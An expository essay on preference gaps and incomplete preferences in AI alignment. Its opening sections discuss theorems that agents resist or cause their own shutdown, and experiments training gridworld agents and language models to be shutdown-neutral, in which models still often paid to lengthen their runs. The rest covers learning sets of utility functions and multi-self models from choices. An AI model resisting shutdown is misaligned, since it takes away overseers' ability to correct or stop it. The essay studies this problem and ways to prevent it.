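Thornley wants to use gaps to keep advanced AI systems from resisting shutdown. He and others have proved that agents meeting some ordinary-looking conditions will often have a reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley's version of the proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards, and that it doesn't care, consequences aside, whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from staying on, and to cause shutdown if it prefers what it expects afterwards.

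*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way round these theorems. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a *trajectory* is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. Such an agent would care how well it works in a trajectory of a given length, but would have no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one.

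An agent with complete preferences can't be like this. If it does excellent work in one longer run and nothing in another, a short run can't tie with both, just as anchovy can't tie with both mushroom and pepperoni. An agent with incomplete preferences can leave the short run unranked against both longer runs.

Outside a simple test environment, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but its actions make different lengths more or less likely. The proposal's goal is therefore *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Deriving neutrality from preference gaps requires additional premises. One is that an agent with no preference between two lotteries will prefer not to give anything up to shift probability between them. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to a person who freely decides to settle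 a choice by flipping a coin and then spends money to bias the coin.

A set of utility functions would not make an agent neutral. If the agent has a gap between a short run and a long one, some function in the set assigns the long run higher utility. According to that function, a better chance of the long run is worth some small sacrifice. The agent would therefore have a gap between making the sacrifice and not making it, and could do either. A neutral agent never makes the sacrifice, so its preferences can't be of the kind that Dubra and colleagues' theorem describes.

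To train agents with the right gaps, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent goes through the same environment many times, and on run number i its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first run was long. On the second run, choosing long again multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and choosing short multiplies it by about 1.05. Alternating would earn more reward, but the agent can't tell one run from another, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can. Thornley and colleagues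 prove that every optimal policy does this.

The tests used simple agents that moved around a small grid and collected coins. In the main example, a run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a button. Neutrality scores ranged from 0, if the agent always chose the same length, to 1, if it chose each length half the time. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99, and agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20. The agents with the new reward performed almost as well as the ordinary agents, collecting 90% of the value available in runs of the length they had chosen, compared with 94%.

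The agents also stayed fairly neutral when one run length offered much more than the other. With one coin available at each length, neutrality remained above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This matters because designers often won't know how much an agent could achieve in runs of different lengths.

### Results with language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their early results for language models depended partly on the order in which the prompts listed the options, so they repeated the work with larger models and a random order. The October 2026 version of the paper reports the new results for four models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters.

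Each training prompt described a task and let the model choose when it would be shut down and, usually, whether to deliver better or worse work. Before training, the models nearly always chose the same shutdown time when they saw a prompt repeatedly, with neutrality scores of 0.23 or less. After training, they scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on new kinds of task and still almost always delivered the better work.

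The harder test was whether the models would also become neutral about risky choices, which they had not seen in training. In one example, a model has a 65% chance of a short run, in which its work will score 3, and a 35% chance of a long run, in which it will score 9. It can raise the chance of the long run to 75%, but its work will then score 2 points less in either run. This would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximizer of expected score would do it, but a neutral agent would not.

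The table gives the share of answers in which the models paid. In the second test, paying typically raised the expected score by only about 0.4 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, training for gaps | Small-gain test, ordinary training | Small-gain test, training for gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
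| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Training for gaps made every model less willing to pay, but on the main test all four still paid at least about two thirds of the time. The models had learned to choose lengths at random without becoming neutral, so at least one of the premises linking random choice to neutrality probably doesn't hold for them. The small-gain test gave more encouraging results, but the researchers added it after noticing that the effect was largest when there was little to gain.

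Added randomness in the models' answers after training is unlikely to explain these results. Randomness alone would push the shares towards 50%, but two models went slightly below that on the small-gain test. The models also behaved sensibly in other cases. They paid in only 3% to 8% of answers when paying lowered the expected score as well, and they took the action in at least 95% of answers when it improved their work for at least one run length and harmed it for none.

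Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a neutral one presses it half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer run would offer. He calls such losses a "high safety tax" and doubts that the arguments about shutdown are strong enough to justify them.

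Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out what an agent could gain from a longer run. The agent's owner may well prefer two coins to one, and so loses out when the agent takes the shorter run. The agent has no preference between the two runs, so it loses nothing by its own preferences. An agent can therefore avoid every dominated plan and still earn its owner less than it could have, because avoiding dominated plans only prevents losses by the agent's own preferences.

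### How complete do language models' preferences look?

Language models seem to have few preference gaps when nobody has trained them to have any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function with some random variation to the answers. A single function fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. The larger models were also more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles.

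This is weaker evidence of complete preferences than it seems, because the models had to pick one of the two outcomes. A forced choice can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, or a person's. If a model gives each answer half the time, the fitted function assigns the two outcomes nearly equal utility. The small-improvement test could show whether the model has a gap.

The models that Cullen and colleagues trained come close to passing this test. They often split their answers between a short run and a long run even when the long run would score several points more. When the length is fixed, they almost always choose the higher score. Indifference between the two lengths would not produce this pattern.

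Ordinary training had the opposite effect on Qwen3-14B, lowering its neutrality score from 0.23 to 0.03. This fits the suggestion in *Why Not Subagents?* that training can complete a system's preferences. The training gave more reward for higher-scoring work, whatever the length of the run, so the model learned to rank runs of different lengths by their scores. It didn't need to suffer losses from gaps in its preferences for this to happen.

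## Could a value learner recover a set of utility functions?

A forced choice between two options can't reveal a preferential gap, and value learners often have only forced choices to learn from. To infer preferences from these choices, a learner needs an assumption about what people do when they have no preference. If people may also answer that they prefer neither option, a learner can in principle recover their preferences, including the gaps. Even then, it can't always recover the concerns behind those preferences, because different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences.

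### Two sets that look alike

A learner that doesn't yet know what someone wants may also work with a set of utility functions. Suppose it thinks the person choosing a pizza cares either only about the first concern or only about the second. Its set then contains the same two functions that the person has, but the learner assumes that only one of them is right and doesn't know which.

The difference shows when the learner asks whether the person would rather have mushroom or anchovy. "Anchovy" rules out the second function, and "mushroom" rules out the first. "Neither" rules out the person having only one of the functions, because each function on its own ranks the two pizzas. The learner can make sense of this answer only if it has also considered that the person might have both functions, so its hypotheses have to be sets of functions. Enough answers may leave it with one hypothesis, but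 if that hypothesis contains two functions, further data won't reduce them to one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, draw this distinction in reply to a criticism of assistance games. The criticism is that AI systems should learn with sets of probabilities, because they may lack the information to assign exact ones. They answer that how a machine learns is separate from what it learns about. A machine can assign exact probabilities to hypotheses in which the person has several utility functions.

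They demonstrate this with a simulated person who has two utility functions over options on a line. After 100 choices, the learner recovers both curves, except for differences that wouldn't change the choices, with a band of uncertainty around each. More data would narrow the bands but wouldn't merge the curves.

The person may also be the one who lacks information. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) describes Alice, who is choosing a laptop and doesn't know whether she will use it for simulations or for office work. The paper uses the same model for her as for someone who knows what the laptop is for but is torn between speed and weight, since two functions can reproduce the choices in both cases. Finding two functions therefore doesn't show which case applies. The learner would have to ask Alice again once she knows what she needs. If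 she can then rank laptops she couldn't rank before, the gap in her preferences came from missing information.

### What complete data would identify

Suppose the learner can ask about any pair of lotteries, and the person makes no mistakes and reports every pair they can't compare. By the uniqueness theorem of Dubra and colleagues, the learner can recover the closed convex cone that the person's utility functions generate, and nothing more. It can't learn how many concerns the person has or what units each is measured in. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict preferences, since all the sets of functions the learner can't tell apart imply the same preferences.

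Without lotteries, the learner recovers much less. It can't tell whether anchovy scores 3 or 300 on the first concern, and the difference affects how the person compares a pepperoni pizza with a gamble that has a 10% chance of anchovy and a 90% chance of mushroom. If anchovy scores 3, the gamble is worth 1.2 on the first concern and 1.9 on the second, so the person prefers pepperoni, which scores 2 and 3. If anchovy scores 300, the gamble is worth 30.9 on the first concern but still 1.9 on the second, so the person has a gap. A learner that has only asked about choices between pizzas, without gambles, can't predict whether the person will prefer pepperoni or have a gap. This is a problem for an assistant, which nearly always has to choose under some uncertainty.

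One solution is to ask about gambles. Benavoli and colleagues treat each gamble as a separate option and learn its score directly, without assuming that it is the average of its prizes' scores. Their learner could therefore represent someone like Mira, who might violate Independence. But it can't compute a gamble's score from its prizes' scores, so it will probably need more answers.

Even when a person has only one utility function, a finite number of answers may not lead to it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out in *Recovering Utility* that a learner may have a function that fits all the answers at every stage, and yet these functions may approach the wrong one as the answers accumulate. This can happen even when only one function of its kind represents the person's preferences, which economists often argue is enough to recover it from choices. As a simple illustration, suppose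 that after *k* answers the learner uses the true function divided by *k*. Each function fits every answer, but the functions shrink towards one that is zero everywhere, which represents indifference between all options.

Fixing the scale would solve that problem. Chambers and colleagues give a more general condition, that the options have an agreed direction of improvement. For example, a bet that pays more whatever happens should be better. They prove that under this condition, for many standard models, data good enough to recover a person's preferences are also good enough to recover the utility function. They allow for mistakes as long as people are more likely to choose what they prefer, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. These results assume complete preferences. When someone has to choose between two options that their preferences leave unranked, neither option is correct, so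 the condition on mistakes doesn't apply.

### What forced choices hide

Benavoli and colleagues examine what a learner observes when a consistent person with two utility functions has to choose. The person has a gap between x and y if x scores higher on one function and y scores higher on the other. (The condition printed in the paper has a sign reversed.) To choose, the person adds the two scores, with weight *w* on the first function and 1 − *w* on the second, and picks the option with the higher total. For each choice, they draw a new weight between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with mean *t* and strength *s*. The greater the strength, the closer the weights stay to the mean.

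Let *a* be x's lead over y on the first function and *b* its lead on the second, where a negative lead means that y is ahead. The person picks x if *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b* is positive. When *s* is large, *w* roughly follows a normal distribution with mean *t* and standard deviation τ, where τ² = *t*(1 − *t*)/*s*. The weighted lead is then roughly normal too, with mean *ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* and standard deviation τ|*a* − *b*|. So the chance that the person picks x is about

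Φ( (*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*) / (τ|*a* − *b*|) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than *z*.

Suppose the person choosing a pizza has a mean weight of 1/2 and a strength of 9, so that τ is 1/6. Pepperoni's lead over anchovy is −1 on the first concern and 2 on the second. The weighted lead has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3τ, which is also 0.5, so the person picks pepperoni with probability Φ(1), or 84%, and anchovy 16% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that anchovy beats pepperoni only when *w* is above 2/3, which is one standard deviation above the mean weight. The exact beta distribution gives almost the same probabilities.

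The person never picks mushroom over pepperoni. Pepperoni leads by 1 on both concerns, so its weighted lead is 1 whatever weight they draw.

A learner that assumes one utility function has to treat the changing answers as mistakes. Standard models of mistakes add the same amount of noise to every comparison, so that people slip more often when two options are close in value. On such a model, 84% corresponds to a lead of one standard deviation. Anchovy leads mushroom by this much and pepperoni leads anchovy by this much, so pepperoni should lead mushroom by two, and the person should pick it 98% of the time. In fact they pick it every time. The size of the error depends on how the person deals with gaps:

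| How the person settles a gap | Anchovy over mushroom | Pepperoni over anchovy | Pepperoni over mushroom | Constant noise predicts for the last pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses equal weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Draws a weight around one half | 84% | 84% | 100% | 98% |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If the person tosses coins, the learner can detect the problem quickly, because ten picks of pepperoni in a row would be very unlikely if one function with constant noise were the right model. If the person draws weights, the learner needs about 130 straight picks of pepperoni over mushroom before the chance of such a run under constant noise falls below 5%. This assumes the person never presses the wrong button. If they do so 2% of the time, the difference disappears. If they always use the same weights, their choices are exactly those of someone with complete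 preferences.

So the pattern of noise carries information about the second utility function, which a learner discards if it assumes that the noise is constant. The learner can use this information only if it knows how the person settles gaps in their preferences. Someone with complete preferences but shifting tastes could also behave as in the second row, by ranking all the pizzas with a new weight each day. The learner could not distinguish the two people from any number of forced choices of this kind. If it let them say that they have no preference, the person with shifting tastes would never say so about these pizzas.

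The same reasoning applies when the learner watches someone carry out plans. The agent in the earlier two-day example accepts only the swap from mushroom to anchovy on Monday and only the swap from anchovy to pepperoni on Tuesday. No fixed weighting explains both days. A learner that assumes one reward function will attribute the difference to noise and expect the agent to refuse both swaps on some days. An agent that draws a new weight each day never refuses both, because doing so isn't best at any weight.

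Forced choices are also the usual data for aligning language models. A person picks the better of two answers written by a model, and developers train a reward model to predict such picks, then use it to train the language model further. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start" because the people comparing answers generally can't say that two are incomparable. Their own result supports a milder criticism. The picks still contain some information about gaps in people's preferences, but a reward model with one score and constant noise can't use it, and developers could get the same information much more easily by adding a "neither" button.

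They also show why the mistake could be dangerous. A machine that is overconfident about what a person wants, and treats the person's changing answers as errors, has a reason to act without consulting that person.

### Letting people accept several options

A choice function contains more information than forced choices do, because the person lists every acceptable option on a menu. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out three conditions on choice functions:

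- *Chernoff.* An option that is acceptable on a menu stays acceptable if you remove other options.
- *Expansion.* An option that is acceptable on each of two menus is acceptable on the menu that combines them.
- *Aizerman.* If you remove only unacceptable options from a menu, none of the other unacceptable options becomes acceptable.

The pizza choices meet all three conditions. Someone would violate Chernoff by accepting anchovy when all three pizzas are available but rejecting it when the only alternative is mushroom. They would violate Aizerman by accepting only pepperoni when all three pizzas are available but accepting both pepperoni and anchovy once mushroom has sold out.

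With finitely many options, a choice function meets all three conditions exactly when there is a set of utility functions for which the acceptable options are those that no other option on the menu beats on every function. Such a choice function is *Pareto rationalizable*. A 1985 survey by the economist Hervé Moulin includes this result and a similar one for choice functions that meet Chernoff and Aizerman but may not meet Expansion. In that case, the acceptable options are those that rank first on at least one utility function.

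The two rules agree whenever there are only two options, so a learner needs menus of at least three to find out which rule a person follows. For example, a ham pizza scores 2.2 on the first concern and 1.8 on the second. It beats pepperoni on the first concern and anchovy on the second, so both rules accept it when it is paired with either one. When all three are on the menu, nothing beats ham on both concerns, so the first rule still accepts it. But ham doesn't come first on either concern, so the second rule rejects it, which violates Expansion.

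If the learner knows that the person follows the first rule, it can predict every other choice from their choices between pairs, because an option is acceptable exactly when nothing on the menu beats it in a direct comparison. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more options. From the pairwise choices, the learner can work out the person's preference order and the smallest number of utility functions that can reproduce it, but the person may have more concerns than that.

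### Learning the functions from examples

A practical learner also has to predict choices among options that nobody has asked about. It can do this if it knows each option's features, such as a laptop's speed and weight, and learns utility functions of those features. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, trained a neural network to turn an option's features into two numbers, which serve as its scores on two utility functions. The predicted choice is the set of options on the menu that are not dominated, where an option is dominated if another scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one.

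Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, or loss, which has two main parts. Let *z* with subscripts *i* and *k* be option *i*'s score on function *k*. The first part applies to each option *j* that the person accepted, and adds up, over every other option *i* on the menu,

max(0, min over *k* of (1 + *z*ᵢₖ − *z*ⱼₖ)).

This is zero if *j* is ahead of *i* by at least 1 on some function. The second part applies to each option *i* that the person rejected:

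min over *j* of the sum over *k* of max(0, 1 + *z*ᵢₖ − *z*ⱼₖ).

This is zero if some option is ahead of *i* by at least 1 on every function. The pizza scores make both parts zero on every menu. If the network instead gave each pizza its equal-weights average on both coordinates, pepperoni would beat anchovy by half a point on both. Because the person accepts anchovy, the loss would then include a penalty of 1.5, which is the half point plus the margin of 1.

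One further term keeps similar options close together, and another pulls all the scores towards zero. When Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier removed the first term, the predictions became significantly worse.

They tested the network on 14 artificial problems from research on optimizing several objectives at once. For each problem they generated 40,960 menus of ten options, with the choices determined by the problem's objectives. The score was the average of the percentage of accepted options and the percentage of rejected options that the network predicted correctly, so random guessing would score 50%. The network beat that on every problem and averaged over 90% on five. It always used two functions, though some problems had five objectives.

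The 2023 method replaces the neural network with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here makes options with similar features likely to have similar scores. The learner starts with one such distribution for each utility function and updates them all with each observed choice. The updated distributions measure the remaining uncertainty about each function.

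To update, it needs the probability of each choice given the scores. For a menu of two options, the probability that the person accepts only x is the product, over all the functions, of

Φ( (*u*ₖ(x) − *u*ₖ(y)) / σ ),

where *u*ₖ is the *k*th function and σ sets how often people make mistakes. The probability that they accept only y has the same form with x and y exchanged, and the remaining probability goes to accepting both. If σ is 1/2, the person accepts both anchovy and pepperoni about 98% of the time, and accepts only pepperoni from a menu of pepperoni and mushroom about 96% of the time. For larger menus, the formula has a factor for each pair of accepted options and one for each rejected option. The factor for a rejected option is high if at least one accepted option probably beats it on every function.

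Larger menus make learning harder because the person doesn't say which of the accepted options beats a rejected one. In a simulation with two utility functions, the learner's estimates were less accurate for menus of five options than for menus of three.

### How many functions?

The Gaussian-process learner chooses the number of functions by trying one, then two, then three, and so on. For each number, it estimates how well it would predict every choice from all the others. A standard approximation lets it do this without starting again for each choice. The table gives some of the results, with higher scores (closer to zero) being better:

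| Number of functions | Simulation with two functions, 50 menus of three | AM dataset, three functions | EDM dataset, three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −16,335 | −5,646 |
| 2 | −34 | −186 | −138 |
| 3 | −42 | −152 | −136 |
| 4 | −50 | −160 | −158 |

The method found the right number of functions in every case the paper reports. On the EDM dataset, three functions beat two by only a small margin, so it might be hard to get an exact count of someone's concerns when there are more than a few.

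AM and EDM are two of five datasets of physical measurements. AM, for example, records the roughness, tensile strength and elongation of 3D-printed parts. The researchers used three measurements in each dataset as three utility functions and generated choices between pairs from them. They compared their method with a learner that has a single function and needs a winner for every pair. Where the three functions disagreed, they supplied one either by majority, so that an option won if it was better on two of the three, or by tossing a coin. The table shows the share of correct predictions on pairs that the learners hadn't seen:

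| Dataset | Several functions | One function, winner by majority | One function, winner by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 90% | 84% | 74% |
| EDM | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| Jura | 91% | 87% | 84% |
| Slump | 91% | 93% | 83% |
| Vehicle | 93% | 89% | 80% |

The learner with several functions does better in nine of the ten comparisons. Some of this advantage may be built in, since the learner assumes the same rule that generated the choices, and nobody can predict a coin toss. The majority column is the fairer comparison, and there the learner does better by 4 to 6 percentage points on four datasets and worse by 2 on Slump.

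The Gaussian-process method also outperformed the neural network on ten of the artificial problems, when both had the correct number of functions. The network often failed to find functions that fitted even its training data. Gaussian processes are slow on large datasets, though. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the time for the basic computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Approximations can greatly reduce this time.

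### From simulated choosers to people

These tests used rules as the choosers, and people are likely to cause problems that the rules didn't, such as ties. The 2023 method assumes that no two options are equally good, so a person with a single utility function should accept exactly one option from each menu. Whenever someone accepts two, the learner has to attribute it to a second function or to a mistake. But ties were common in Gerasimou's experiment, even though most people came close to maximizing one utility function. On such data, the learner would probably find a second utility function in people who have only one. The large gap between the scores for one and two functions wouldn't prevent this error, because ties would produce such a gap too.

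Another problem is that people can't always tell similar options apart. In a model used by Benavoli and colleagues (2025), a person has one utility function but accepts both options if their utilities differ by no more than some limit. This model fits the pizza choices. If mushroom has a utility of 1, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 3, and the limit is 1, the person prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no other preferences. So a learner can't tell from choices among three pizzas whether someone has two concerns, or has one concern and can't tell similar pizzas apart.

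A value learner can test whether someone has only one utility function and a limit by improving each option in turn. Such a person prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than the limit. Suppose someone prefers better-paid law to law and better-paid music to music, but can't choose between better-paid law and music, or between better-paid music and law. If they had only one utility function and a limit, each raise would have to add more than the limit, so the two together would add more than twice the limit. That total also equals better-paid law's lead over music plus better-paid music's lead over law, so at least one of those leads would exceed the limit and the person would have a preference. This is a good reason to define a preferential gap as a lack of preference that persists when *either* option is improved, and a learner should test both.

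Real people also won't answer enough questions for some of these methods. Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier trained their network on about 33,000 menus for each problem. In the experiments on incomplete preferences, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people about 26 menus, and Nielsen and Rigotti asked for 50 comparisons. The Gaussian-process method found the right number of functions from 50 menus, but the options on those menus each had only one feature, and the simulated person made no mistakes.

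Developers could get more data by combining the answers of many people, as they do when they train language models. But disagreement between people then looks like a gap in one person's preferences. If half of the people prefer anchovy to mushroom and the other half prefer the reverse, two utility functions will fit the combined answers well, even though everyone has complete preferences. Benavoli and Azzimonti suggest that some of their methods could be used this way on purpose, with each function representing a different person. To learn about gaps in any one person's preferences, the learner would have to track who gave which answer.

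## Could a value learner recover a coalition of subagents?

Someone's set of utility functions is enough to predict what they prefer. If those functions belong to subagents, it might also be useful to learn how many members the coalition has, how much power each one holds and what rule they use to settle conflicts. A learner may also need to infer hidden state, such as which member is currently in control. It can't determine most of this from choices alone.

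### Different coalitions, same choices

Suppose the pizza committee gains a third member, whose score for each pizza is the average of the other two members' scores (mushroom 1.5, pepperoni 2.5, anchovy 2). This member makes no difference to the committee's choices under the veto rule, just as a third concern of this kind made no difference to the person's preferences. A learner therefore cannot tell whether the committee has two members or three, however many offers it observes.

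Under majority voting the third member would matter. It would side with the first member to swap mushroom for anchovy, and with the second to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so the committee would rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. But other coalitions rank the pizzas in this order too:

| Coalition | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members who add their scores | 3 | 4 | 5 |
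| Two members who multiply their scores | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Three members who vote | Loses to both | Beats mushroom | Beats both |
| One member | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gambles can distinguish some of these. A gamble with a 75% chance of anchovy and a 25% chance of mushroom has expected scores of 2.5 and 1.25, which multiply to 3.125. The members who multiply therefore prefer this gamble to a sure anchovy pizza, which scores 3, even though they prefer anchovy to mushroom. Nobody who maximizes the expected value of one utility function would do that. But the two members who add their scores could still be a single person, since the sum of their scores is itself a utility function.

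Power is just as hard to determine. When members add their scores, doubling one member's weight and halving its strength of feeling leaves every choice unchanged. The rule may also depend on something the learner can't see, as the market's response to an offer depended on who owned the peppers.

### How many selves are enough?

Economists have studied how many selves it takes to explain choices that no single ranking can explain. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who picks one option from every menu. A group of rankings explains these choices if, for each menu, at least one ranking places the chosen option above the others on that menu, so a different self can be in charge of each menu.

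They prove that N − 1 rankings can explain any choices at all among N options. Suppose someone picks mushroom over pepperoni and mushroom over anchovy, but picks pepperoni when all three pizzas are available. Two rankings account for this:

- pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy
- anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni

The same two rankings would also have explained the opposite pick from either pair. The general method for building such rankings starts with an option that the person doesn't pick from the full menu (here mushroom). Every other option gets a ranking that puts it first and mushroom second. If the person picks mushroom from a smaller menu, that menu lacks some other option, and mushroom is the highest available option in the missing option's ranking. So with three pizzas, a theory of two selves fits every possible pattern of choice.

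The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices becomes informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options N grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. By the bound in their proof, this share is already negligible at 30 options, so it would be striking if three rankings explained someone's choices among that many. But the learner would need to see choices from about a billion menus to be sure that they did. A real person will answer only a few dozen, and a handful of rankings will fit many different patterns of choice over so few menus.

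The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices also needn't match their number of selves. Kalai and colleagues discuss a restaurant customer, invented by Luce and Raiffa, who chooses chicken over steak but switches to steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Two rankings explain this, but the customer may have only one taste in food and take frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen. If a customer always orders the second-cheapest wine, the number of rankings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of wines, rounded up, so it is three for eight wines and four for sixteen. A learner that counted each ranking as a self would therefore count one more self in the same customer when the list had sixteen wines instead of eight.

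In this model a single self decides each choice, so it describes compromise poorly. It would need more than 40 rankings to explain a voter who always picks the median of 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation may be that the voter tries to balance two opposed rationales.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study selves whose preferences combine in each decision. They find that without a limit on the number of selves, a researcher can typically derive no testable prediction, even knowing exactly how the preferences combine. They measure irrationality by counting violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that someone who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed. The number of violations that a rule for combining preferences is guaranteed to be able to explain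 grows linearly with the number of selves. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that under an extra assumption called scale invariance, at most five selves per violation are needed, except in special cases. A learner that allows fifty selves can therefore explain almost any record with ten violations, so explaining one is not evidence that the person has fifty selves.

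Some rules for combining subagents limit the behavior they can explain, so a learner can test them. A fixed weighted sum can't explain a single violation, however many subagents it includes, and a veto committee that has swapped mushroom for pepperoni will never swap back. But even if a person's choices fit the veto rule, the learner may not be able to tell whether the person has two subagents or three.

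Some violations might help to identify the rule. Shoppers tend to pick an option more often when the menu also contains something clearly worse than it, and they tend to favour options in the middle of a range. De Clippel and Eliaz argue in *Reason-based choice* that both effects may come from bargaining between a person's selves. In the pizza example, suppose each self counts the pizzas on the menu that it ranks below a given pizza, and the person picks the pizza whose lower count is highest. With only anchovy and pepperoni on the menu, both have a lower count of 0, so they tie. When mushroom joins the menu, both selves rank at least one pizza below pepperoni, but the second self still ranks nothing below anchovy, so the person picks pepperoni. Under the Pareto rule from the previous section, both pizzas would have remained acceptable. A learner could use this difference if it had already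 narrowed the possible rules to a short list.

### Members and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general limit. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. A learner sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

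The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. These explanations fit the behaviour perfectly and are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever is most rewarding right now.
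- The person wants to avoid doing what they do, and the planner picks whatever is least rewarding right now.

Every explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, and the simplest ones contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that it is longer, and their results assume a reasonable programming language. But any sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and plans perversely.

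Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve the problem, which remains even if the learner can predict everything the person will do.

Their paper is about a single reward function, but its argument also applies to coalitions, with the members in place of the reward and their bargaining rule in place of the planner. A perverse committee could have both members' scores for the pizzas reversed and accept a swap only if no member gains and at least one loses. It would accept the same swaps as the original committee. An assistant that inferred the perverse committee and tried to please its members would replace pepperoni with mushroom.

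No sensible designer would accept the perverse committee, and a mild assumption, such as that people choose what they want more often than not, rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they can't be learned from observation, and they point out that people must share some of them to agree about each other's motives as often as they do. The result is therefore more worrying for ordinary cases, where people disagree about which assumption is right, than for extreme ones.

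Maud sets her alarm for six and then keeps hitting the snooze button. She may be a coalition with a member that wants to sleep and has a lot of power in the morning. Or she may have one goal, getting up at six, and a planner that works badly when she is drowsy. Both accounts can predict the same behaviour, but sleeping late serves something Maud wants on the first and is a mistake on the second. A learner that looks for coalitions has to tell members from mistakes, and Maud's behaviour doesn't show which explains her sleeping late.

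### Goals that take turns

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, points out that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even if only one produced it. Researchers have nevertheless built methods that look for several reward functions, which they call intentions. They do this by fixing the bargaining rule in advance, assuming that one intention is in control at any moment and that the person or animal pursues it fairly well.

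The early methods sorted whole demonstrations by intention. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, proved that a quick initial sorting gives nearly the best set of reward functions if the kinds of behaviour differ enough. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also estimated the number of intentions, and found that guessing too high or too low made the results worse. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) allowed the intention to change partway through a demonstration.

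Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let the switches between intentions depend on everything that has happened so far. A small neural network takes this history as input and gives each intention a probability. The method multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that intention would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives a mouse a 70% chance of seeking water and a 30% chance of heading home. The mouse turns left, which it would do 90% of the time if it wanted water and 20% if it wanted to go home. The products are 0.63 and 0.06, so the chance that it wants water rises to 91%. The method then fits a reward function to each intention, weighting each step by the probability of that intention at that step, and repeats the process until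 the results stabilize.

In a simulation, Sheng and colleagues tested whether this method could recover hidden state. An agent on a five-by-five grid headed for a goal but sometimes ran into barriers. Each barrier added 15 percentage points to its chance of giving up and turning back, up to 90%. The method had no access to the number of barriers the agent had met, but its estimate of the agent's intention followed that number closely. The researchers specified in advance that there were two goals, and the method recovered both more accurately than older methods did.

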